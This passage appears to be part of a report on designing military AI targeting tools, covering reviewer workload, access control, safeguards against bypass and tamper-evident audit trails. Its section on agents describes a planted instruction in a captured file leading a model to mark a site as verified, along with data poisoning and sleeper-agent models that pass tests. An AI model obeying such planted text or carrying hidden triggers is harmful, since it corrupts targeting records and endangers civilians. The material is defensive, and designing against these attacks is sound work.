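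The average review time also overstates how long reviewers have when targets arrive quickly. If 400 of the 1,000 targets arrive in the first two hours, each of the twenty reviewers has six minutes per target during that period. A specification should therefore state the shortest review time in the busiest hour.

Some accounts describe much less time than this. An Israeli officer recalled 20 seconds per target for Lavender, which would let one person clear 180 targets an hour. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think such accounts were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

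### Four ways to make people look

Procedures can protect some review time from the pressure to approve. The table shows how many of the 28,800 minutes each procedure would use. These times are assumptions, which a buyer should replace with measurements.

| Procedure | Assumed minutes per target | Share of time, 1,000 targets | Share of time, 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before seeing the tool's answer | 2 | 7% | 35% |
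| Compulsory check of the evidence | 5 | 17% | 87% |
| Forced pause | 1 | 3% | 17% |
| Second reader who repeats the first two steps | 7 | 24% | 122% |
| All four | 15 | 52% | 260% |

At 15 minutes per target, the twenty posts could put 1,920 targets a day through all four. With 5,000 targets, there would not be enough time for even the first two.

In one design, the operator examines the image and the record without the tool's label and enters an answer before seeing the recommendation. This shows when the tool changed someone's mind, but it isn't enough to keep people from deferring. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps. Experienced analysts may resent having to enter an answer when the image is clear. Requiring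 the step only for cases near civilians and a random sample of the rest would make it less of a burden.

The tool should include a compulsory evidence check that nobody can complete without looking at the evidence, such as marking every entrance on the newest image. If the check is only a box labelled "I have reviewed the imagery", people will tick it in a second without looking. A 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs encourage people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

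Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions of this kind, meant to make people reason analytically, reduced overtrust. The participants were planning healthy meals, so the result may not carry over to a headquarters at war. A pause before the advice gives people time to form their own view. If the pause is instead a countdown on the "approve" button, they may spend it on something else, such as answering a message. Giving advice only on request would suit identifications but would be dangerous for warnings, because an officer who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask about one.

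If two readers each miss 20 per cent of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same outdated image, they may miss the same 20 per cent. The second reader should therefore start from different evidence and not see the first reader's answer, because agreement raises confidence even when it is random. People may still not use the extra advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people screening X-rays simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants underused both. There also has to be a rule for when readers disagree, and the safer one is to take the target off the list until a third person resolves the disagreement.

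These steps matter most for tools that are nearly always right, because after 300 correct recommendations, checking the next one carefully feels like wasted effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What Maven's speed figures count

Published claims about how much time Maven saves range from a factor of tens to thousands, partly because they count different things.

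In the best-known comparison, Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100 with only 20 people. They say the corps performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The ratio of 2,000 to 20 is also 100, so the time and staff figures may describe the same saving, and multiplying them to get 10,000 could count it twice.

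Palantir's technology chief claims that one person now plans in hours what took fifty people two weeks, which is a saving in planning labour. Fifty people working 40 hours a week for two weeks put in 4,000 hours, so if "hours" means four, the claimed saving is a factor of 1,000. The Los Angeles Times reported that preparing target lists in the Iran war went from taking hours to several minutes, a factor of perhaps 50. Kahn and colleagues also cite a Bloomberg report that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which is a measure of how fast information is passed on.

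The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran is a count of strikes. It depended on aircraft, missiles and target records that existed before the war, so we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on a case that day.

These claims can all be true, because software can find, format and forward a file a hundred times faster while a person still takes as long as ever to compare two photographs. None of the figures shows how long staff spent verifying a target, or what share of targets turned out to be wrong. A buyer who hears "a hundred times faster" should ask which step the supplier timed, how many people did it before and after, and how many errors each method produced.

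### The case for speed, and the reply to it

A mobile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and the people it kills may be civilians, so deciding slowly can also be a mistake. Armies facing such weapons have good reason to shorten the time between detection and attack, and Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to do so. Relying on human judgement under stress isn't always safer. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. On this view, officers need training in when to rely on the machine, and the cadets' results suggest that training might work.

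Critics reply that speed weakens the human check that is supposed to make speed acceptable. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who must choose quickly from a list of targets that a drone's software supplies. One is a mislabeled civilian aircraft, and the pilot might not notice the error in the rush. The case is imagined, but USAARL found that aviators complied more with automation under heavier workload, which supports the argument. Reviewers are then most likely to defer to the tool when their queue is longest, and a fast tool lengthens the queue. Kahn and colleagues add that standard procedures may instruct staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, a danger that better operator training wouldn't remove.

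The military case for a short review is strong when the target can move or is about to attack, but weak when it is a building that has stood for ten years, unless something inside is about to be moved or used. If software cuts an hour's preparation to five minutes, a commander can spend twenty more minutes on verification and still finish 35 minutes sooner. Commanders should set review times by how soon the target could escape or do harm, and require any officer who wants to shorten the review of a fixed site to explain what would be lost by waiting.

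## Limiting who can use the tool and what it connects to

Review steps offer no protection if a hurried officer can bypass them, for example by approving a target they nominated themselves or lowering the threshold until the target list is long enough. Access control is the set of software-enforced rules on who may see, query, change or approve what. An integration constraint limits what the tool may connect to, or what may pass through it without a further check.

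### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. An administrator creates a role such as "imagery analyst", lists its permissions and assigns people to it. When a sergeant changes post, the administrator changes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions. Roles become unwieldy when access depends on more than the job. A headquarters with five jobs, six regions and four levels of secrecy would need 120 roles to cover every combination.

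Attribute-based access control uses rules about the user, the record and the situation. One rule might let people edit a record if they are analysts, work on its region, hold a high enough clearance and are on duty. The software checks these conditions at every request, so it depends on accurate labels. If nobody has entered a record's region, the software must either refuse everyone or admit everyone, and it should refuse edits. A targeting tool can combine the two methods, using roles to set the outer limits and attributes to narrow them case by case.

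If each application enforces access rules separately, a user may get around them by opening the same database with a different program. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a method that enforces the rules inside the database, down to single rows, columns and fields. An analyst could then be allowed to edit a site's description but not the date of its last check, which would change only when someone completed a check.

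Under the principle of least privilege, each user gets only the permissions the current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Suppose, hypothetically, that spies take over one account in 10,000 each year, or about ten accounts. If every user can edit target records, all ten intruders can too. If only 2,000 users can, spies would gain that power on average once every five years. The true rate would be higher because spies would target those 2,000 people, but security staff would also have far fewer accounts to watch closely.

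Separation of duties divides the powers needed for a dangerous task so that no one person can complete it. The strict form forbids anyone to hold two of these powers. A looser form lets people hold both but not use them on the same target. HotNews.ro's *NATO cumpără un sistem militar bazat de tehnologii de AI* relays a Financial Times report that 20 to 50 soldiers can analyse the data from a battlefield with systems like Maven. A team that small may need the looser form, because strict separation of every power could stop its work on a night shift.

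### A permission table for a targeting tool

This is one defensible way to divide the powers. It adds the power to grant permissions, because someone with only that power can acquire all the others.

| Power | Who should hold it | What the same person must not do | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query records | Analysts, operators, lawyers and approvers, within their region and clearance | No forbidden pair, except for administrators | Not applicable |
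| Edit a target record | Analysts responsible for the area | Approve strikes; nominate the same target | Changing the evidence to fit the strike |
| Change a threshold | A technical officer, on the commander's written order | Nominate or approve | Lowering the bar to fill a list |
| Update the model | Engineers | Sign off the test of the new version; nominate or approve | Putting an untested version into use |
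| Nominate a target | Targeting analysts | Approve strikes; edit the same target's record | Pushing a case through alone |
| Approve a strike | The commander with legal authority | Edit, nominate or enter a new threshold | Approving one's own work |
| Read the full logs | Auditors and investigators | Change records, settings, models or targets | Auditing one's own work |
| Grant permissions | Two security administrators acting together | Hold any other power in the table | Giving oneself every power |

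The commander still decides the threshold and is accountable for it. A technical officer enters the change, so a second person can ask for a new error sample first. Similarly, an analyst who finds a mistake while preparing a nomination can propose a correction, which a colleague accepts or rejects. No user needs to alter or delete logs, so nobody in the table has that permission.

The software has to apply these rules to people, not accounts, because someone with both an analyst's account and a commander's account could otherwise nominate and approve the same target. Administrators can search regularly for anyone who holds a forbidden pair of powers, and they should find no one.

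Requiring two signatures to change a threshold does little if both people report to a superior who is demanding more targets. The officer who described strikes at a lower Lavender threshold said the pressure came from superiors, so splitting the task between two subordinates might have changed nothing. At least one of the people involved in changing a threshold should report to someone who isn't accountable for the number of strikes.

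### The Army's memo on its own prototype

In September 2025 a US Army official found that a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), lacked most of these controls. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It does much more than targeting, but it also carries orders to fire. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms under a $100 million contract. Anduril claims that soldiers used its software to fire 26 live howitzer missions (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

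Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote in the 5 September memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. Anyone who stole a single account would have had access to everything, and investigators would have struggled to find out what the thief had read or changed.

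The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 unassessed flaws, many of which could be trivial. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

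Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true but doesn't address the finding that the system as a whole let every user see everything. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that staff had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials also said the fixes had let an exercise on 15 September go ahead on time, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

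The Army itself gave these assurances, and Garciga's remark about the last application concerns flaws in code. In their published replies, neither the Army nor the companies said which limits on users they had added or whether the system now logged users' actions.

Later reports cover the applications in more detail than the users. By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and an Army official said each one went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it was added. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) also describes a test in which monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it.

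GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress of the programme's schedule and cost, gives a small reason for caution. It cites an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026 that left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. In October, Anduril won the work for the next stage, which starts with I Corps and could earn the company as much as $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

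The episode partly supports the Army's defenders. An official inside the organisation found the faults in a prototype, described them bluntly and apparently got a quick response, as a security review is meant to do. But it is easier to require access limits and logging before any real data enter a system than ten days before an exercise.

### Software as a user

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which files to open, which searches to run and which other software to use. If it runs under the account of the person who started it, it has all of that person's permissions. An agent run this way to summarise ten documents for a senior analyst could also change any record the analyst can change.

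The agent should have its own account, with narrower limits than any human user's. It can read the records for the case in hand, but not the whole database. It can write drafts in a separate area, and an analyst copies what is correct into the target record. It can trigger harmless steps, such as requesting a new satellite image or sending a case to an analyst. It should not be able to nominate or approve targets, change thresholds or permissions, or send anything to a weapon.

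The limits matter because a language model receives both its orders and its documents as text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. For example, a captured file might contain a hidden instruction to mark a certain site as recently verified. An agent that can edit the record may enter a new date, and everyone who opens the record later will see what looks like a recent check. If the agent can only write drafts, an analyst may notice that no image supports the claim.

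Filters can catch many hidden instructions, but an armed force processes many documents. If agents read 10,000 documents a day and one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, a filter that stops 99 per cent of these will still miss one every ten days on average. An enemy who learns what the filter misses can send more documents of that kind.

A stronger design divides the work between two agents. The first reads outside documents but has no access to target records. It passes on only fixed fields, such as a date, a location and a building type from a set list. The second agent can read the records but never receives the original text. A field that accepts only a date can't carry an instruction, though the date may still be false. Useful details may not fit any field, so a remark that children have been entering through a new gate, for example, should go to an analyst in full.

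An enemy can also corrupt the model itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour. They also warn of sleeper agents, models that behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and some research suggests that the hidden behaviour can survive safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. Good test results are therefore not enough protection. Limits on what the agent's account can do still apply when the model is corrupted, if separate software enforces them.

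Permission to add or relabel training data needs the same protection as permission to update the model. If relabeling doesn't require a second person's approval, one analyst could corrupt the model by labeling a thousand schools as barracks, with no need to break into the system. Permissions can't stop false information that comes from a genuine source. A decoy or spoofed sensor signal reaches both the tool and the analyst through approved channels, and only evidence from an independent source is likely to expose it.

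### The vendor as a user

A company may have staff inside the headquarters, send updates from outside and run some of the equipment itself. Each gives it a different kind of power over the tool.

Several former senior US military officials now work for Palantir, and the Los Angeles Times reports that some of them, with high-level clearances, work in Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They keep the software running inside secure systems. On-site engineers can repair a fault in minutes, but being cleared to see secrets doesn't mean they need to see live target files. They can do most repairs on a copy filled with invented records. When they need the real system, a military employee can grant them access for a few hours and watch the work.

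Some governments want stricter limits on vendor staff. German Vice Admiral Thomas Daum said that letting industry staff see national German datasets was "out of the question", according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and Europe business, responded to such worries by saying that customers decide whether the company's employees help run the system. Those who do are citizens of the customer's country and hold its security clearance. That reduces the risk of foreign spying, but they still work for a company with an interest in how its product appears to perform.

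Whether a supplier can switch off or alter a deployed model depends mainly on where it runs. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can switch it off or alter it at any time. If it runs on the customer's own isolated network, the supplier can't reach it directly but can still influence it through the next update.

Whether an AI supplier could interfere with the military's use of its model came before American courts in 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government argued that the company might use future updates to interfere with military operations. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a court declaration that the company lacked the access to disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)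 reports that the company later told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used the model, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in claiming that it couldn't alter a deployed model, but the claim is more credible because the government's lawyer, arguing against the company, did not dispute it at a hearing in March. The government also conceded that it had no evidence the company could update Claude on Pentagon systems without permission, though it said an audit was under way (S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*). A harmful change could still arrive in an update that the customer has accepted.

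Mosley made a similar promise in October about NATO's version of Maven, saying that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch it off. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) points out that this is a company's assurance, not an independent technical finding. A customer can test part of this claim by running a copy with no outside connection and the clock set past the licence's expiry date. NATO's version also accepts language models from several suppliers, including Mistral and Meta, which makes the models easier to replace, but not Maven itself.

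A supplier that can't switch off its software can still stop maintaining it. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that an isolated network slows repairs because the company can't fix a fault from outside. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* estimated that removing Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems would take at least three months, and cited Defense One's warning that operators would have to reconfigure data inputs and revalidate the replacements.

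The update process therefore needs to be quick for security repairs but slow for anything that changes recommendations. Garciga told Stone that the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on might soon get a "continuous authority to operate", which would let the Army deploy updates faster. Faster deployment makes sense for security repairs, but before any update goes live, staff can run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases. If any recommendation changes, the update should go through full testing, however the supplier labels it.

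### Four checks between a recommendation and a strike

Permissions govern what each person may do, while integration constraints stop a case from moving forward until it meets a condition.

| Constraint | What it prevents | What it costs | How people get round it | Sign of a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct path from recommendation to weapon | A strike that nobody has ordered | Time to release each order | A script that confirms orders automatically | Approvals at regular intervals, seconds after each recommendation |
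| No-strike check that nobody can skip | An attack on a listed school or hospital | False matches, and delay if the list is unavailable | Moving coordinates slightly, or editing the list | Changes to a location or the list just before approval |
| Block on records past a set age | A strike based on an old label | Analysts' time and new images | Marking records as checked without looking | Hundreds of checks by one account in an hour, with no images opened |
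| Cap on nominations per reviewer | Approval faster than anyone can read | Fewer targets each day | Shared accounts, or several buildings in one nomination | One account active in two places, or more buildings per nomination |

The software can send a recommended target's coordinates to the weapon system, but the weapon system should accept them only with an approval from a separate account that the tool can't use. No one should have to retype the coordinates, because an error of one in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the aim point by about 110 metres, more than the distance between the school and the naval base at Minab. Armies that want to fire within seconds will find even the approval step slow. The delay is easier to justify for a fixed building than for a launcher that is about to fire.

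Nobody should be able to skip the no-strike check, but a commander may sometimes have lawful grounds to proceed despite a match, because a protected site can lose its protection. Overruling a match should require a second officer, a lawyer and a written reason. The check has to cover the whole area the weapon could damage, because a building next to the target may be on the no-strike list. It also has to run again just before the strike, in case someone has added a site since the approval. If the connection to the list fails, the tool should hold the nomination, because otherwise any network fault would let a nomination bypass the check.

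A limit on the age of records can be based on how quickly buildings change use. In the earlier invented example, about 3 per cent of buildings changed use each year. If a commander will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that a label is out of date, the limit *t*, in years, comes from

0.97^*t* = 0.95

which gives about 1.7 years, or 20 months. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the limit is only four months. This puts a price on the commander's tolerance for error, because a shorter limit requires more checks. Under pressure, staff may pay that price only on paper. An account that marks 300 records as checked in an hour has spent 12 seconds on each.

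The cap should be based on how long a proper review takes. At the 15 minutes assumed earlier for all four review procedures, each reviewer's cap is four nominations an hour. Twenty reviewers working one 12-hour shift each could then clear at most 960 targets a day, slightly fewer than American forces hit on the first day in Iran. A commander who needs more has to find more reviewers or accept a shorter list. Reviewers may treat four an hour as a quota, so their superiors shouldn't judge their performance by it.

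### Shared accounts and emergency overrides

People often share accounts because logging in is slow. Major General Patrick Ellis told Axios that an earlier version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other security controls running in the background. A single login removes a strong reason to share accounts, but whoever picks up an unlocked tablet may be able to act as its owner. One login a day can be enough for viewing a map, but nominating or approving a target should require a new confirmation, such as tapping an identity card, which soldiers can do with gloves on.

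Shared accounts also undo the other protections, because the software treats several people as one user and can't verify that the nominator and the approver are different people. An account that is active for 20 hours a day, or in two buildings at once, almost certainly has more than one user. Punishing those users without fixing the login will probably lead them to hide the sharing better.

Emergency overrides are harder to judge because some are necessary. If soldiers are under fire and the second officer is dead or out of contact, a rigid block could get them killed. Many hospitals handle a similar problem with "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted file at once but alerts others and prompts a later review. A targeting tool can allow the same kind of override for the age block and the cap. The override should open one case, expire within minutes, require a short reason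 and alert someone outside the chain of command. The no-strike check should run even in an emergency because it takes only seconds, and no emergency justifies installing an untested model.

The share of cases that go through an override is the most useful warning sign. If it rises from 20 in 1,000 cases to 300, overrides have become routine. Commanders may be ignoring the rule, or the rule may not fit the operation, so someone has to read the recorded reasons to find out. If all 300 give the same reason in the same words, that suggests officers no longer think about the decision.

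### Harm from too few connections

Access barriers that keep intruders out can also keep warnings from people who need them. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times, but an analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army official for networks, complained in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* that data were "siloed in all these different places". He described a plan to bring the data together, protect them and run AI on the result. That would make a forgotten note easier to find, but it would also expose more data if an account were stolen, so the combined system needs finer permissions.

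Connections can also fail during an operation. Some soldiers testing NGC2 in 2026 temporarily lost access to parts of it. A targeting tool that loses its connection may keep showing yesterday's no-strike list as if it were current. The tool should show when the list was last updated and stop accepting nominations once its copy is too old.

The best way to keep the tool secure without blocking warnings is to let more people raise a doubt than remove one. Anyone who can see a record should be able to attach a doubt to it, and the doubt should hold up the nomination until an analyst with authority over the record resolves it. If the approver isn't cleared to see the evidence, the screen can still show that contrary evidence exists and which office to call. One-way data links can bring public maps and updated lists of schools into a secret network without letting secrets out.

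A careless or hostile user could attach doubts to everything. Each doubt should therefore carry its author's name and cite some evidence, and supervisors can suspend the right to add doubts for anyone who misuses it. A false doubt about a fixed building usually takes up half an hour of an analyst's time, but one about a mobile launcher could lead to deaths, so an analyst should be on call to resolve doubts about launchers within minutes.

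## Keeping a record that can show who decided what

Livingstone reports that when House Democrats asked the Pentagon about AI's part in the Minab school strike, they also asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff normally review planned targets again in the last day or two before a strike, and that if something seems odd they can have software compare old and new satellite images. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

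An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct a recommendation and what people did with it. With a good audit trail, an investigator could answer both questions in an afternoon.

### The fields, and one record in full

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a civilian disaster-warning system that logs the time, model version and data sources for every recommendation. City staff had worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, and with the log in place they rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5. But those three fields cover only the software, so they can't show whether anyone read the recommendation. Nor does a high trust rating show that anyone could be held to account.

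The table is an invented record of a strike on a building that turned out to be a food market. The third column gives the question each field is stored to answer.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case 0417, Building 6, with its outline on the map | Which building did people discuss? |
| Inputs and dates | Satellite image, 2 May 2030; two intercept reports, 30 April, same source; town map, 2029; last real check of the building, 7 March 2028 | How old and how independent was the evidence? |
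| Software | Detection model 4.2; drafting model 7.1; prompt version 31; all settings | Which component produced what? |
| First output | "Vehicle depot in military use", with the full draft report | What did the tool recommend before anyone edited it? |
| Score and threshold | 83%; threshold 80%. Major R lowered it from 85% on 6 May, on Brigadier T's order | Why was this case on the list? |
| Warnings on the operator's screen | 13:52, "Last check 26 months ago"; 13:52, "2029 map labels this building a food market" | Who could have known? |
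| Operator's own answer | Sergeant L, 13:51, before seeing the tool's label: "Warehouse, use unclear" | Did the tool change anyone's mind? |
| What the operator opened | New image, 74 seconds; old image, 12 seconds; map, never | Did anyone look at the evidence? |
| Changes | 13:56, Sergeant L deleted the sentence about the market. Reason: "Map unreliable" | Where did the doubt disappear? |
| Nomination | Sergeant L, 13:57 | Who put the case forward? |
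| No-strike check | 13:58, list of 8 May, no match within the blast area | Was the list current? |
| Override | 14:02, Captain M lifted the block on old records. Reason: "Time-sensitive target" | Who set a safeguard aside, and why? |
| What the approver saw | Page 1 of report version 3, stored as a picture, with the age warning and without the map entry | What did the approver know? |
| Approver's actions | Colonel D, page open 19 seconds, no image opened, 36 cases waiting | Was there time to judge? |
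| Approval | Colonel D, 14:06, identity card | Who gave the order? |
| Afterwards | Second no-strike check 14:29, no match; strike 14:31; assessment due 11 May | Did anyone check the result? |

A log that kept only the approval would read "Case 0417, Colonel D, 14:06". An investigator with the full record learns that the building would not have been listed before 6 May, that Sergeant L removed the only sign of a market, and that Captain M called a warehouse time-sensitive. The investigator can then put a specific question to each of them and to Brigadier T.

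Two of these fields are easy to get wrong. The record has to store what appeared on the screen, because a warning may be in the database even though the person who needed it never saw it. The software should count viewing time only while the image is in front and the user is active. Otherwise, an image left open while the user is away will look like a careful review.

The record's software field needs a separate entry for each model. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains that Maven is a platform into which the military plugs models from outside suppliers. An investigator who reads only "Maven recommended it" therefore can't tell which supplier's model to examine.

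The record should also preserve exact wording, because a report can become more or less certain each time someone passes it on. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* compares chat messages with what an aircrew said before an American strike in Afghanistan. At 5:38 a.m. the analysts watching the video wrote that two children were at a red SUV. The pilot passed this on as "two possible children". He later told an investigator that the crew said "possible" when they weren't sure of something the analysts had identified. Without both records, nobody could have traced the extra word to him. A language model that shortens a report can also add or drop such a word, so the system should keep every draft.

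### Making later changes visible

People who fear blame may want to alter the record after the event. Strict permissions make this harder, but an administrator may still be able to do it, so the log should also be tamper-evident, meaning that any change leaves a visible trace.

The usual method relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a code of 64 characters from a file of any length. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

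hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

As a toy example, suppose the entries are 71, 15 and 40, and the rule is to multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. The hashes are 71, 512 and 624. If someone later changes the first entry to 91, the hashes become 91, 652 and 604, so the last hash no longer matches even though the last entry is the same. Under this toy rule, a forger could easily restore the original last hash by adjusting another entry, but SHA-256 makes that practically impossible.

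Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the system can send its latest hash every ten minutes to an office outside the command. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if someone later changes an entry it covers, the recalculated hash won't match the office's copy. A forger can therefore escape detection only by limiting changes to entries made since the last transmission.

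The chain protects whatever people wrote, even if an analyst lied by marking a building as checked without looking at it. It also won't contain a strike that officers arranged by telephone and never entered. Auditors can find such strikes by comparing the log with the armed forces' count of bombs and missiles used, and asking for a case number for each weapon.

### Why asking the model again is not enough

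If a supplier stores only the question, an investigator often can't recover the original answer by asking the same language model again. The software usually picks each next piece of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Engineers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most likely piece, but the answers may still differ.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. An analyst's answer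 can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system at the time.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally likely. If "barracks" is only slightly more likely than "warehouse", a rounding error can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word it chose. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines sent one large model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which were identical only for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also changed the responses, and that reasoning models were especially prone to this because an early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

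Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so takes more computing time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines forced the sums into a fixed order and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a smaller model, with about 61.5 per cent more computing time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version. At that rate, a report that took 30 seconds would take about 40, and a headquarters can surely wait that long when the target is a fixed building. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes another scheme that runs at full speed, checks the result and redoes it only if it differs from the standard answer.

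Even perfectly repeatable arithmetic won't reproduce the original answer if the data have changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the randomness inside a model from variation that enters through searches, databases, memory and other programs. This matters most for agents, which decide what to look up. Suppose an agent identifies a building as a barracks on Monday, a missile hits it on Tuesday, and staff correct the database on Wednesday. When asked the same question on Thursday, the agent identifies the building as a school.

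The system therefore has to save certain things when it produces a recommendation:

- the complete text that the model received, including standing instructions and retrieved documents
- every search the model ran, and what came back
- the output, word for word
- the model version, software version, settings and random seed, which is the starting number for the random choices

The stored output is the evidence of what people read. A replay helps when nobody can explain how the model reached its recommendation, because engineers can remove one document from the saved input and see whether the recommendation changes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress in September 2026 that this kind of reconstruction is harder for more complex systems.

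### A strike that nobody could match to the AI list

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Schuyler Moore of Centcom was referring to these strikes when she spoke about AI's help in finding targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

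Two years later, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Centcom spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then wrote that Centcom had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents this as an admission that the military can't tell whether specific strikes relied on AI. But the quoted sentence concerns only one strike, and a press officer may not have had access to records that exist elsewhere. Still, the second reply undermines the first, because if the command couldn't match the strike to Moore's list, "no indication" may only mean that nobody looked. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, says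 they haven't so far examined the technology used in choosing targets.

Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, has already created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label helps an investigator only if it stays attached when someone copies the product into a target file. Nearly every strike will soon involve AI, so merely recording that it was used won't help an investigator much. The record should name the task AI performed, such as detecting the vehicle, ranking the target or drafting the report.

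### Barisha, where Maven's part came out seven years later

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. American aircraft attacked three men in a van heading towards the compound, killing two and blowing off the right hand of the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. He says he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

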